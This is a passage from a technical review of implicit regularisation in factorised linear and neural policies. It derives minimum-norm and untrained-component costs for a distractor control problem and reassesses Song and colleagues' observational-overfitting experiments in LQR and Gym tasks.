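The leftover term vanishes under the two conditions in the previous section: no initial response to unseen directions, and no initial overlap between seen and unseen directions in the hidden layer. The argument needs both because, during training, the response changes at a rate proportional to the overlap, and the overlap changes at a rate proportional to the response. Both stay at zero if they start there, but if only the response starts at zero, the overlap can make it nonzero.

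### Elementwise products and few inputs

A preference for using few inputs comes from another kind of factorisation, in which every input has its own chain of weights. In the simplest version, the weight vector is an elementwise product, w = u ⊙ v, which means that wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Theorists call such a model a diagonal linear network, because each layer is a diagonal matrix. They usually study the form

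wᵢ = uᵢᴺ − vᵢᴺ,

where N is the number of layers and both terms start at the same value α, so that every weight starts at zero. For two layers this is the elementwise product in different coordinates, since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v).

With two layers, gradient flow multiplies uᵢ² by some factor exp(θᵢ) and divides vᵢ² by the same factor, which gives

wᵢ = α(exp(θᵢ) − exp(−θᵢ)).

The gradient of each example's error is proportional to that example's inputs, so the vector θ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. When training adjusts w directly from zero, w is also such a sum, which makes it the minimum-norm solution. In the diagonal network, w depends on θ through the exponential. If α is large, θ stays close to zero, where the formula is nearly linear, and the result is nearly the same as in direct training. If α is small, θ must become large before the weights can grow, and moderate differences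 in θ then produce very large differences in w.

A single training example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2 is enough to show the effect. Every solution of 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits. The smallest ℓ2 norm belongs to (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs, and the smallest ℓ1 norm belongs to (1, 0), which ignores the second. Solving for the end of training gives the following weights on the second input:

| Starting value α | w₂ with two layers | w₂ with three layers |
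|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.387 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0007 |

The two-layer column follows from θ₁ = 2θ₂. When w₁ is close to 1, exp(θ₁) is about 1/α, so exp(θ₂) is about 1/√α and w₂ is about √α. The unwanted weight w₂ goes to zero as α does, but reducing α a hundredfold makes w₂ only ten times smaller.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, work out how fast this happens in general. They assume that an exact fit exists and that exactly one solution has the smallest ℓ1 norm. The rate depends on a constant ϱ, which they define using all changes to this solution's weights that preserve the fit. Such a change may reduce the ℓ1 norm on the inputs the solution uses, but it must add weight on inputs the solution ignores. ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the reduction to the added weight,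 and it is always below 1. In the example, taking 1 away from w₁ requires adding 2 to w₂, so ϱ = ½.

With two layers, the distance to the minimum-ℓ1 solution shrinks in proportion to α^(1−ϱ), which is √α here. With three or more layers, it shrinks in proportion to α, whatever ϱ is. Earlier work proved only upper bounds and did not specify the exponent for two layers. Matt and Stöger add matching lower bounds, so the faster rate with three or more layers is not an artefact of the proofs.

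They also checked the rates numerically, with 300 inputs, 60 training examples and a true weight vector with five non-zero entries. Without noise in the targets, the error fell at the predicted rates. With noise, an exact fit must reproduce the noise too. This takes many more non-zero weights, and ϱ rises close to 1, so the two-layer rate α^(1−ϱ) becomes extremely slow. At 3% noise, a two-layer model with α = 10⁻⁷ still recovered the true weights less accurately than the minimum-ℓ1 solution, whereas deeper models matched its accuracy from larger starting values. These runs used mirror descent, an algorithm that finds the end point of gradient flow without simulating the layers, so they give little indication of how long ordinary gradient descent would take from such small starting weights.

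The sparse preference does not carry over to the product K2K1 with full matrices. Suppose we replace every observation o with a rotated copy Qo and start the first layer at K1Qᵀ instead of K1. Gradient descent then goes through the same sequence of actions. Independent Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be K1Qᵀ as K1, so training treats all rotations alike. But the number of non-zero weights changes when the observation rotates. A fully connected linear policy with this kind of start therefore can't have a built-in preference for giving particular inputs zero weight, although the data may still lead it to do so.

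Sparse solutions aren't always better. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) find that, for regression on Gaussian data with more inputs than examples, which kind of solution predicts best depends on how the true weights are distributed. They also cite an earlier experiment with an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 images. A training method that favours small ℓ1 norm did worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and one that favours small ℓ10 norm, which mainly penalises the largest weights, did best.

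### Lazy and rich training

At α = 100 in the two-layer example, the weights u₁ and v₁ start at 10 and finish at 10.02 and 9.98. At α = 0.0001, they start at 0.01 and u₁ grows to almost 1. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy, or the kernel regime, and the second kind rich. In lazy training the layers' weights hardly change, so the multipliers that they apply to the gradient stay almost constant. The model then behaves like an ordinary linear model with fixed features, and training favours solutions with a small ℓ2 norm or a small value of a closely related measure. In rich training the multipliers change a lot, which produces sparse and low-rank solutions.

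In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) trace how theorists identified what controls the transition. Early work found that very wide networks train lazily. In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed that networks of any width train lazily if their initial weights are large enough. For diagonal networks trained on squared error, Woodworth and colleagues derived a formula in 2020 that moves smoothly from the ℓ1 norm at small initial weights to the ℓ2 norm at large ones. They found that a width of k has the same effect as making the initial weights √k times larger. One intuition is that the speed factor from the previous section adds up the squared weights of all the hidden units, so many small units can move the end-to-end weight as fast as a few large ones.

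Width also matters for full two-layer products. If the weights have variance 1/h, where h is the width, K1ᵀK1 and K2K2ᵀ start close to the identity however wide the layer is, while K itself starts near zero. Training therefore has no long plateau. The 1/√h bound of Min and colleagues applies, but its constant can be large because it grows exponentially with the size of the targets.

The theorem also covers larger initial weights, with variance 1/h^γ for γ between ½ and 1. The multipliers then grow with width, which makes training lazier, but the bound shrinks only as h^(½−γ). Halving the bound takes sixteen times the width at γ = ¾, compared with four times at γ = 1. The rate is slower because larger random weights create more accidental overlap between seen and unseen directions.

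In fully observed regression, small balanced layers and very wide random layers therefore lead to nearly the same policy, although training is rich in the first case and can be lazy in the second. The regime affects the final solution much more in matrix completion and in diagonal networks. A narrow product with moderately large random weights meets neither set of conditions, so its untrained component can stay far from zero.

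In classification, the usual losses approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. Moroshko and colleagues show that with such a loss, a diagonal network reaches the rich regime from any finite initialisation if it is trained for long enough, but that much training can be infeasible. If each layer weight in an N-layer network starts at a large value r, the network leaves the lazy regime only when the training loss has fallen to about exp(−rᴺ), up to a constant in the exponent. For r = 10, that is roughly 10⁻⁴³ with two layers and 10⁻⁴³⁴ with three. In their simulations at ordinary initial sizes and training losses, the solutions matched neither the lazy nor the rich prediction.

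## Does that preference remove dependence on distractors?

In the one-step distractor problem, every training observation is paired with the complete correct action, −s. A single matrix trained from zero therefore converges to the minimum-norm policy, and a factorised policy with small initial layers ends close to it. The minimum-norm policy relies more on the signal than on any one distractor, but it still uses the distractors. How much it uses them depends on the number of training environments, not the number of layers.

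### The minimum-norm policy

The observation in environment i is Oᵢs, where Oᵢ is the stacked matrix [Wc; Wi]. A policy fits that environment exactly if KOᵢ = −I. Song and colleagues solve the case where the training environments' distractor maps are mutually orthogonal, meaning WiᵀWj = 0 whenever i and j differ. Orthogonality requires at least mn distractor inputs.

The minimum-norm policy has no component outside the training span, so it has the form

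K = Λ₁O₁ᵀ + … + ΛₘOₘᵀ

for some n × n matrices Λᵢ. Two different environments share only the signal, so OᵢᵀOⱼ = I, while OⱼᵀOⱼ = 2I. Fitting environment j then requires

(Λ₁ + … + Λₘ) + Λⱼ = −I.

The sum in brackets is the same for every j, so all the Λⱼ are equal, and each must be −I/(m + 1). Substituting this back gives

K_min = −[ m/(m+1) · Wcᵀ  1/(m+1) · (W₁ + … + Wₘ)ᵀ ].

Under K_min, the signal supplies m/(m+1) of the correct action in each training environment, and the distractor supplies the remaining 1/(m+1). The split is even with one environment and 10/11 to 1/11 with ten. The signal gets the larger share because weight on it helps in all m environments, while weight on one distractor helps in only one. K_min still uses the distractors because using both gives a slightly smaller sum of squared weights than using the signal alone. The sum is nm/(m+1) for K_min and n for the ideal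 policy, or about 9.1 and 10 when n and m are both 10.

Stopping training early doesn't improve the ratio of signal to distractor weights in a single matrix that starts from zero. At K = 0 the gradient is proportional to O₁ᵀ + … + Oₘᵀ, and it stays proportional to that sum as K moves along it. The signal and distractor weights therefore stay in the ratio m to 1 throughout training, and stopping early only makes both smaller.

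Independently drawn distractor maps overlap a little, so these fractions are no longer exact. If mn ≤ p, the signal's average share is at least m/(m+1) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

### What the remaining dependence costs

Song and colleagues' main theorem gives the expected cost over all environments when a single matrix starts with independent normal entries of standard deviation ψ and trains until it converges. The cost has two parts. After simplification, the part due to the minimum-norm policy is

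E₁ = n/(2(m+1)²) · (1 + mn/p),

and the part due to the initial weights is

E₂ = (ψ²n²/2) · ((m+2)/(m+1) − m²n/((m+1)p)).

Song and colleagues use n = 10, p = 1,000, m = 10 and ψ = 1 for their plots. With these values, E₁ is 1/22, or about 0.045, and E₂ is 50. A policy that does nothing has a cost of n/2 = 5. The minimum-norm policy therefore removes 99% of the cost, but a matrix that starts at ψ = 1 has ten times the cost of doing nothing in new environments, even though it fits all ten training environments perfectly.

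About nine tenths of E₁ comes from responding too weakly to the signal, and the rest comes from reacting to the new distractor. E₁ falls from 1.26 with one environment to 0.045 with ten and 0.001 with a hundred, which is the most environments this construction allows at these sizes.

E₂ is large because the training span has only mn = 100 of the 1,010 dimensions, and the policy's responses to the other 910 keep their random starting values. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call such directions a frozen subspace. For ordinary regression with fewer examples than inputs and little noise, they find that the error due to the initial weights is proportional to the variance of those weights and to the fraction of input directions that are frozen, which is 90% here. In the distractor problem, E₂ equals 50ψ², so it drops to the size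 of E₁ when ψ is about 0.03.

### What factorising changes

The cost in environment i depends on K only through KOᵢ, so the rows of its gradient lie in the training span. Training therefore never changes K(I − Π) for a single matrix or K1(I − Π) for a factorised policy, where Π is again the projection onto that span.

An exact fit makes the trained part, KΠ, equal to K_min, so the two forms end at

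- K_min + K(start)(I − Π) for a single matrix;
- K_min + K2(end)K1(start)(I − Π) for the factorised policy.

The second line is the formula of Min and colleagues from the previous section. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2022) proves the corresponding result for any number of layers, with the product of all the later layers in place of K2. K_min's weights on the signal and on the training distractors do not change between the two lines, so factorising changes only the untrained component.

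The untrained component includes a direction made entirely of inputs that did vary in training. The policy

[ Wcᵀ  −(W₁ + … + Wₘ)ᵀ ]

reads the signal and subtracts all the training distractors. In every training environment the two parts cancel, so its output is always zero and the data say nothing about how much of it to include. Adding −1/(m+1) times this policy to K_min gives exactly the ideal policy. The choice between the signal and the training distractors is therefore part of what training leaves undetermined, and only the right initial weights would lead gradient descent to the ideal policy.

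Chatterji and Long note that random initial weights usually give a poor guess at the true function, although they could help by luck. In their simulations, three-layer linear networks trained on 100 noisy examples had more error when the first or last layer started with larger weights. As the initial function approached zero, the trained function approached the minimum-norm solution. They found no benefit from depth, either in their bounds or in their simulations with random starts.

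### The scalar example

The scalar example from the first section has one signal input and a separate distractor input for each environment, and the correct action is −s. With two training environments, the minimum-norm weights (c, d₁, d₂, d₃) are (−2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0). Gradient descent on a single matrix, starting from zero, reaches these weights because the signal weight receives a gradient from both environments and so moves twice as fast as each training distractor's weight, which receives a gradient from only one. In the unseen third environment the action is −⅔s, and the expected cost is 1/18, or 0.056.

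If the single matrix instead starts at (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), its initial action is zero in both training environments, as it is when the matrix starts at zero. Training then changes the matrix by the same amount, so it ends at (−1, 0, 0, 0), the ideal policy. If the signs of the starting values are reversed, it ends at (−1/3, −2/3, −2/3, 0), which relies mainly on the distractors. All three runs have identical training costs at every step.

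Now take a factorised policy with one hidden unit. Let its output weight v start at 0.1, its input weight on the unseen distractor also start at 0.1, and its other input weights start at 0. The initial end-to-end weight on the unseen distractor is 0.01. During training, v² minus the sum of squares of the three trained input weights stays at its initial value of 0.01. At the end, the trained end-to-end weights are (−2/3, −1/3, −1/3), whose squares add up to 2/3, so

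v² (v² − 0.01) = 2/3,

which gives v = 0.906. The input weight on the unseen distractor is still 0.1, so the end-to-end weight on it has grown from 0.01 to 0.091. For a single matrix, the result depends on which of the factorised policy's starting values it copies:

| Policy | Weight on unseen distractor at start | At end | Expected cost in environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix, same end-to-end start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.059 |
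| Factorised | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| Single matrix, same scale as the layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.094 |

Factorising looks harmful if both forms start from the same end-to-end policy, and slightly helpful if their individual weights start at the same scale. If the starting weight on the unseen distractor had the opposite sign, it would happen to push the action in the right direction, and all three costs would be below 0.056. But when the sign is random, a larger untrained weight is worse on average.

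### Equal layers or equal policies?

The matrix problem gives a similar comparison. Suppose the first layer starts with independent normal weights of standard deviation ψ. K2(end) depends only on the trained part of K1, so it is independent of the frozen part. The expected cost of the untrained component is therefore

E₂ × (average squared singular value of K2(end)),

where E₂ is the cost for a single matrix with the same ψ. Factorising helps in this comparison only if the output layer ends training with singular values below 1, as measured by that average.

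When the hidden layer has width n, the conservation law for the two layers determines how large K2 becomes. Let δ be an eigenvalue of K2ᵀK2 − K1ΠK1ᵀ, which keeps its initial value throughout training. The corresponding squared singular value of K2(end) is

½(δ + √(δ² + 4m/(m+1))).

If both layers start very small, δ is close to 0 and this comes to √(m/(m+1)), or 0.95 with ten environments. Adding more layers makes little difference, because for small, balanced layers the multiplier on E₂ is never below m/(m+1), which is 0.91 here.

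These formulas give the following costs for n = 10, p = 1,000, m = 10, ten hidden units and the same ψ in both layers. Each form also has the minimum-norm policy's cost of 0.045.

| ψ | Single matrix, same ψ | Factorised | Single matrix, same initial end-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 500 |

With small weights, the factorised policy has a cost about 5% lower than a single matrix with the same ψ, but nearly a thousand times higher than a single matrix that starts from the same end-to-end policy. With ψ = 1, the factorised policy does far better than either. Its first layer is then so large that the output layer has to shrink to produce actions of the right size, which also shrinks the response to unseen directions.

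That advantage is fragile. Once the output layer becomes small, K1 trains slowly, so reaching an exact fit from ψ = 1 could take a very long time. The advantage also depends on the width: with 1,000 hidden units and ψ still 1, much of the output layer receives no gradient and stays large, and the untrained component's cost exceeds 40,000. In practice, wide layers usually start with smaller weights.

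In their LQR experiments, Song and colleagues started every layer as a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.5, whatever the number of layers. Each extra layer therefore halves the initial end-to-end policy, while the frozen part of the first layer stays the same size. In the one-step problem, at the sizes used above, two layers started this way end with an untrained component 4% larger than that of a single matrix. In their full LQR problem, the settings for the dynamics and the cost make the optimal action 0.61 times as long as the state, so the output layer doesn't have to grow as much. The same calculation then gives an untrained component about 16% smaller than that of a single matrix.

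A large benefit from factorising in their setting would therefore need another explanation than the policy at an exact fit.

### When the result holds

The derivation holds even if the cost isn't quadratic in K. In full LQR, the cost in environment i still depends on K only through KOᵢ, and it is lowest when KOᵢ equals the optimal policy P. When the fit is exact, the trained part is therefore K_min with P in place of −I.

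Song and colleagues' one-step formula levels off as the number of distractor inputs grows, whereas the gap they measured in full LQR kept increasing. They suggest this is because the non-convex cost leads gradient descent to worse optima. But every policy that reaches the lowest cost in all the training environments has the same trained part. So either the worse optima differ from better ones only in their untrained components, or training stopped before it fitted every environment exactly.

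The result is most likely to fail when the fit is inexact. The two forms learn different directions at different speeds, so their trained parts can differ too if training stops early. The result also assumes that the training states span all n dimensions. If some direction of the state never occurs in training, the policy's response to it is also untrained, even through the signal.

The optimiser also matters, because every update has to be a combination of gradients. This holds for gradient descent with any step size, with momentum or on random batches of data. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can move K1 outside the training span. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, gradually removes the frozen part. *Minnorm training* (2018) proposes an algorithm designed to find small weights. In tests on deep linear networks,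 the algorithm eventually did as well as a linear model from which the experimenters had removed the frozen weights by hand, and the test error no longer depended on the initial scale.

A simpler remedy is to start K1 at zero and K2 at a non-zero value. Training can proceed because K2ᵀG isn't zero, and the untrained component stays at zero throughout. Chatterji and Long's theorem covers this case and gives the same error bound as for the minimum-norm solution. Starting a single matrix at zero achieves the same result.

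The order in which training visits the environments can also matter when no policy fits them all. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study matrix sensing where the target is the sum of a low-rank part shared by all environments and a spurious part that varies strongly between them. Stochastic gradient descent on the pooled data learns both parts. They prove that taking large steps in one environment after another can prevent the model from learning the spurious part, because that part keeps changing and makes training oscillate. In the distractor problem, however, a single policy fits all the environments, and once training has converged to an exact fit from within the span, their order has no effect on the result.

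### Would another kind of simplicity help?

Perhaps factorised training favours the ideal policy by some measure other than the sum of squared weights. To check, consider the policies

K = −[ αWcᵀ  (1 − α)(W₁ + … + Wₘ)ᵀ ],

which fit all m training environments for any α. The ideal policy has α = 1. Multiplying out gives

KKᵀ = (α² + m(1 − α)²) I,

so all n singular values are equal to √(α² + m(1 − α)²). The sum of squared weights is n times the square of this number and the nuclear norm is n times the number itself. Both are lowest at α = m/(m+1), so a preference for low nuclear norm selects the same dependence on distractors as the minimum-norm solution.

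A preference for low rank doesn't help either. Since KOᵢ = −I has rank n, any policy that fits even one environment must have rank at least n. K has only n rows, so every exact fit has rank n, whether it uses the signal, the distractors or both.

The ℓ1 norm does distinguish these policies. In the scalar example with two training environments, the four measures are as follows:

| Weights (c, d₁, d₂) | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm | Rank | ℓ1 norm |
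|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.33 |
| (−½, −½, −½) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |

More generally, suppose each component of the state appears in one signal input and, in each environment, in one distractor input of its own. If the policy puts weight α on the signal and 1 − α on each distractor, with α between 0 and 1, its ℓ1 norm is n(α + m(1 − α)). With one environment, this is n for every α, so minimising it does not favour the signal over the distractor. With two or more, the norm is lowest at α = 1, where the policy ignores the distractors. This is because any weight taken off the signal must be added to each of the m distractors, and the ℓ1 norm counts all of those additions in full. Squaring shrinks the contribution of small weights, which is why the minimum-norm policy spreads its weight.

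A policy built from elementwise products, with a separate chain of weights for each entry of K, has approximately this preference if its weights start small. With two layers and a starting value of 0.0001 in the formula from the previous section, the scalar example ends at (−0.990, −0.010, −0.010). Its expected cost in the third environment is 0.00005, about a thousandth of the minimum-norm policy's, but large starting values remove this benefit. The constant ϱ in Matt and Stöger's rate is 1/m here, so for a given small starting value, more environments also bring the two-layer solution closer to the ideal policy.

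An ℓ1 preference is even more effective here because Song and colleagues' distractor maps are random and spread each component of the state over all p inputs. Each distractor input carries so little of the state that, with n = 10 and p = 1,000, reading the state through one distractor map takes about ten times as much ℓ1 norm as reading it through the signal. A duality argument shows that the ideal policy is then almost certain to have the lowest ℓ1 norm of all exact fits, even with a single training environment. But this advantage depends on the units of the inputs and would disappear if the distractor inputs were large enough.

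Song and colleagues trained factorised policies that were products of full matrices, which have no built-in ℓ1 preference. At an exact fit, these policies therefore keep the minimum-norm policy's weight of 1/(m+1) on each training distractor.

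## What did the original experiments find?

Song and colleagues reported that factorised policies had smaller generalisation gaps in linear control, and that bigger neural networks often did better in unseen environments too. They attributed both findings to implicit regularisation. Their experiments differ in how directly they test factorisation:

| Task | Policies compared | Same set of expressible policies? |
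|---|---|---|
| LQR with random distractor maps | Products with more layers or wider layers | Yes |
| Simulated control tasks with random distractor maps | Nonlinear networks of different depth and width | No |
| Control tasks with the state turned into an image | Three image-reading networks | No |
| CoinRun, a video game | Nonlinear networks of different depth and width, and standard image classifiers | No |

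Only the LQR experiment isolates the effect of factorisation. In the others, the networks also differ in which policies they can express, so an improvement could have several causes.

### Linear policies with exact gradients

In environment i, the policy acts on the state through the matrix KOᵢ. Starting from state s, the total cost over all future steps is sᵀXs, where X solves

X = Q + (KOᵢ)ᵀR(KOᵢ) + (A + BKOᵢ)ᵀX(A + BKOᵢ).

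This equation is linear in X, so a program can solve it exactly and differentiate the cost with respect to every layer. Song and colleagues set A to 0.99 times a random orthogonal matrix and B, Q and R to the identity. Without control, the state shrinks by 1% per step, and the total cost is about 31 times the optimum. The optimal policy shrinks the state to 38% of its length at each step.

The published descriptions give different values for n, the state's dimension. The main text gives defaults of 100 signal inputs and 1,000 distractor inputs, and describes a signal map that preserves the state's dimension, which would make n = 100. The appendix lists n = 10. An earlier workshop version by Song and colleagues lists n = 9 and allows the number of signal inputs to differ from n. The state probably had about ten dimensions, which the signal map spread over 100 inputs. The cost calculation also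 supports this reading, because X has 100 entries when n = 10 but 10,000 when n = 100. The difference matters for interpreting the results because, with 1,000 distractor inputs, 11 training environments are enough to single out the ideal policy if n = 100, but 101 are needed if n = 10. Song and colleagues don't state how many they used in these runs.

Song and colleagues increased the number of 100 × 100 layers in the product and, in separate experiments, the width of the hidden layer in two-layer products. Both changes reduced the generalisation gap. They also reduced three norms of the end-to-end policy: the spectral norm (the largest singular value), the nuclear norm and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Song and colleagues show these reductions as curves, without giving figures in the text. They conclude that gradient descent on a factorised policy favours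 a "simpler" model.

The policy's singular values showed no tendency towards low rank as the number of layers grew. Song and colleagues contrast this with the results on matrix completion. Their choice of control problem makes a low-rank solution especially unlikely. Because A is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix and B, Q and R are the identity, the optimal policy P is also a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. It responds equally strongly to every direction of the state, so a policy of lower rank would leave some directions uncontrolled.

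The gap also grew with the number of distractor inputs. Song and colleagues plotted the gap on logarithmic axes for values of p from about 90 to 1,800 and fitted a line of slope one half, on which quadrupling p doubles the gap.

The gap should not keep growing as √p indefinitely for policies that fit every training environment exactly. Some growth is expected, because a larger p allows more exact fits. Suppose n and m are both 10 and the distractor maps are independent. The minimum-norm policy then takes about 5% of its response from the distractors when p = 200, 8.3% when p = 1,000 and 8.7% when p = 1,800, approaching a limit of 9.1%. The initial weights also have less influence as p grows, because an orthogonal start spreads a fixed amount of weight over more inputs. If the gap does keep growing as √p once p is well above mn, training probably stopped before it reached an exact fit.

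### Does the starting scale explain the improvement?

Song and colleagues varied only the architecture and kept all hyperparameters fixed, which they considered the fair way to measure implicit regularisation. But deeper policies also started smaller. Every layer started as an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.5, so a product of N layers started with all its singular values equal to 0.5ᴺ.

The previous section's two-layer calculation extends to deeper products. The table shows the results for n = m = 10, p = 1,000 and hidden layers of ten units, assuming training reaches an exact fit. The third column compares the size of the untrained component with that of a single matrix.

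| Layers | Singular values at start | Untrained component at end | Singular values at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 84% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 78% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 73% | 0.68 |

The trained component is the same minimum-norm policy in every row, but deeper products end with smaller norms and respond less to unseen distractors. Their singular values stay roughly equal, with no sign of low rank. Song and colleagues observed this pattern as depth increased. It can arise without any change in how much the policy relies on the training distractors.

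Widening the hidden layer of a two-layer product leaves the initial singular values at 0.25, as long as the layer is no wider than the input. The policy's initial scale therefore can't explain the width result, but the frozen weights in the first layer might. A similar calculation gives an untrained component about 34% smaller than that of a single matrix when the hidden layer is as wide as the input, and 16% smaller with ten hidden units. In a narrow layer, the same hidden units carry both the trained response and the frozen weights, so strengthening one amplifies the other. In a very wide layer, the two can stay partly separate.

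These effects are small, however. With an exact fit to ten training environments, a single matrix's cost in new environments would be about 1.1% above the optimum, and a five-layer product's about 0.9% above. If the measured improvement was much larger than this difference, most of it must have come from something else, and unfinished training is the obvious candidate.

With a fixed step size, architecture also affects how far training gets. At the start, a two-layer product with 100 hidden units changes its response to most input directions about a quarter as fast as a single matrix does, and a three-layer product about a sixteenth as fast. Widening the hidden layer to the size of the input nearly doubles the two-layer product's starting speed. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that has learned little may have a small generalisation gap simply because it does badly in the training environments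 too. Song and colleagues plot training and test losses separately in their appendix, which is the right check for this, but their discussion concentrates on the gap.

A better-controlled experiment would start every policy from the same end-to-end matrix and train each until its cost in every training environment was almost optimal. One way to do this is to multiply each of the N orthogonal layers by 0.5^(1/N) instead of 0.5, so that every product starts at 0.5. For two layers of ten units, the calculation predicts an untrained component 30% larger than that of the single matrix. Alternatively, the single matrix could start at 0.25, like the two-layer product. That would halve its untrained component, whereas the two-layer product's would shrink only to 84% of the original size. In both comparisons, the theory predicts that factorising makes generalisation slightly worse.

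If factorised policies still did better in this experiment, the initial scale could not be the reason. Reporting KΠ and K(I − Π) separately would also help, since the theory predicts that KΠ will be the same for all the policies. Neither the workshop paper nor Song and colleagues' conference paper reports such a control, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it since. The experiment would take little compute, because a single-matrix policy with ten actions and 1,100 inputs has only 11,000 weights.

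### Why norm-based bounds did not predict the gap

Song and colleagues also asked whether the layers' weights could predict the gap without testing in new environments. Theorists have derived many bounds for this purpose in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. In 2019, Huan Wang and colleagues gave a bound for reinforcement learning based on Rademacher complexity. Roughly, it measures how well policies in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training environments by earning more reward in those labelled +1 than in those labelled −1. A policy that ignores the distractor earns the same reward in every environment, so it can't match random labels. A class containing only one such policy has a complexity of zero.

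It is hard to calculate this complexity for the policies that training can reach, so theorists usually bound it using the norms of the layers. Such bounds rely on small changes to the model having a limited effect on its loss. Song and colleagues show that the LQR cost has a similar property as long as the policies stay within a bounded, stabilising set. This made it reasonable to try the supervised bounds, which have the form

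(product of the layers' norms) × (a term that counts weights).

The first factor is at least as large as the norm of the end-to-end policy, because the spectral norm of a product can't exceed the product of the spectral norms. For the second factor they tried two expressions. Writing σmax for a layer's largest singular value and ‖K‖₁ for the sum of its absolute weights, these are

Σⱼ ‖Kⱼ‖²/σ²max(Kⱼ) and (Σⱼ (‖Kⱼ‖₁/σmax(Kⱼ))^(2/3))³.

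The first expression comes from Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and the second from Peter Bartlett and colleagues. Both grew too quickly with depth and width. For example, an orthogonal 100 × 100 layer adds 100 to the first sum whatever its scale, and doubling the number of identical layers multiplies the second expression by eight. These terms rose as layers were added, while the measured gap fell.

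Dropping the weight-counting term didn't solve the problem. For depth, the product of spectral norms diverged from the gap at two layers. The Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to its weights, and the product of Frobenius norms had both worked for deeper supervised models but did not work here. For width, Song and colleagues found that only the product of nuclear norms followed the gap, while the products of spectral and Frobenius norms did not.

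A more basic problem is that the norms of K don't measure dependence on distractors. With one training environment, the policy that reads only the signal, [PWcᵀ 0], and the one that reads only the distractor, [0 PWiᵀ], fit equally well and have the same singular values. Any measure based only on the singular values of K, including the spectral, nuclear and Frobenius norms, therefore gives both policies the same score, although only the first works in a new environment. The norms and the gap can still fall together when architectures are compared, for example because both fall when less of the initial policy remains.

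### Penalising the first layer

Explicitly penalising the norms of the layers also reduced the gap in LQR, and penalising the first layer helped substantially. Song and colleagues set this approach aside because they suspected that it worked by exploiting the distractor's fixed position in their artificial observations.

That explanation is clearly right for a penalty applied only to the distractor's columns. But an ordinary norm penalty treats all inputs alike, so it doesn't help the policy distinguish distractors from the signal. Suppose we train a single matrix with a penalty on its squared weights, and the training distractor maps are orthogonal. By symmetry, the signal and the training distractors still receive weights in the ratio m to 1, however strong the penalty is.

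Like weight decay, the first-layer penalty removes the frozen initial weights, and even a weak penalty does this if training lasts long enough. Its success is therefore consistent with the initial weights having caused a substantial part of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because a strong penalty can also narrow the gap by making the policy worse in the training environments.

### Nonlinear policies in simulated control

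The next experiments replaced the linear dynamics with tasks from Gym, a widely used set of reinforcement learning test problems. These included CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where a simulated body learns to move forwards. The observations had the same form as in LQR, with 30 signal and 100 distractor inputs. Song and colleagues trained policies on ten environments using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that estimates its gradients from the agent's experience.

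The first experiments used networks with two layers of 128 hidden units. During training, performance in unseen environments rose considerably in CartPole and Swimmer but not in some other tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks' dynamics explain this difference, because the reward may change more abruptly with the policy in some tasks than in others.

The number of state variables gives a different prediction. CartPole has 4, Swimmer 8 and HalfCheetah 17. With 100 distractor inputs, a linear policy that acts correctly in every training environment must ignore the distractors once there are 26 environments in CartPole, 14 in Swimmer or 7 in HalfCheetah. With ten environments, HalfCheetah should therefore have been the easiest of the three. Song and colleagues don't name it among the tasks that clearly improved, so the number of state variables does not seem to explain the differences.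 But this calculation assumes an exact linear fit, which a nonlinear network trained with PPO may never reach.

Changing the architecture had mixed effects:

- Adding layers improved generalisation in CartPole when the network used Tanh, a smooth nonlinear function that levels off for large inputs.
- Widening the layers helped in Swimmer when the network used ReLU.
- Stacking many Tanh layers made the gradients very small, which could hurt training itself, as it did in HalfCheetah.
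- Residual layers, which add their input to their output, made deeper ReLU networks easier to train and also improved generalisation. Song and colleagues give HalfCheetah as the example.

The paper reports that Tanh consistently generalised better, so the choice of nonlinear function mattered as well as the number of weights. That choice sometimes determined whether adding weights helped at all. Earlier work on grid-world mazes had found no comparable benefit from larger networks, and the paper suggests that the benefit may be specific to overfitting on observations.

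These experiments show that larger policies can generalise better when only the observations vary. They can't show that factorisation is the cause, because adding a Tanh layer or widening a ReLU layer also lets the network express functions that the smaller one can't. PPO's training data also depend on the current policy, so a network that learns faster visits different states and trains on different observations.

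Song and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would carry over to other kinds of training, such as Q-learning, where the agent learns to predict the value of each action. *DR3* argues that implicit regularisation can harm value-based learning from a fixed dataset.

### Memorising a distractor image

For networks that take images as input, Song and colleagues converted the numerical state into an 84 × 84 image using deconvolutional networks, which expand a small array into an image with random filters. One network, the same in every environment, produced the signal half of the image, and another, with different weights in each environment, produced the distractor half. They used the joint positions and velocities from Gym instead of the simulator's own pictures so that a single image would contain the complete state.

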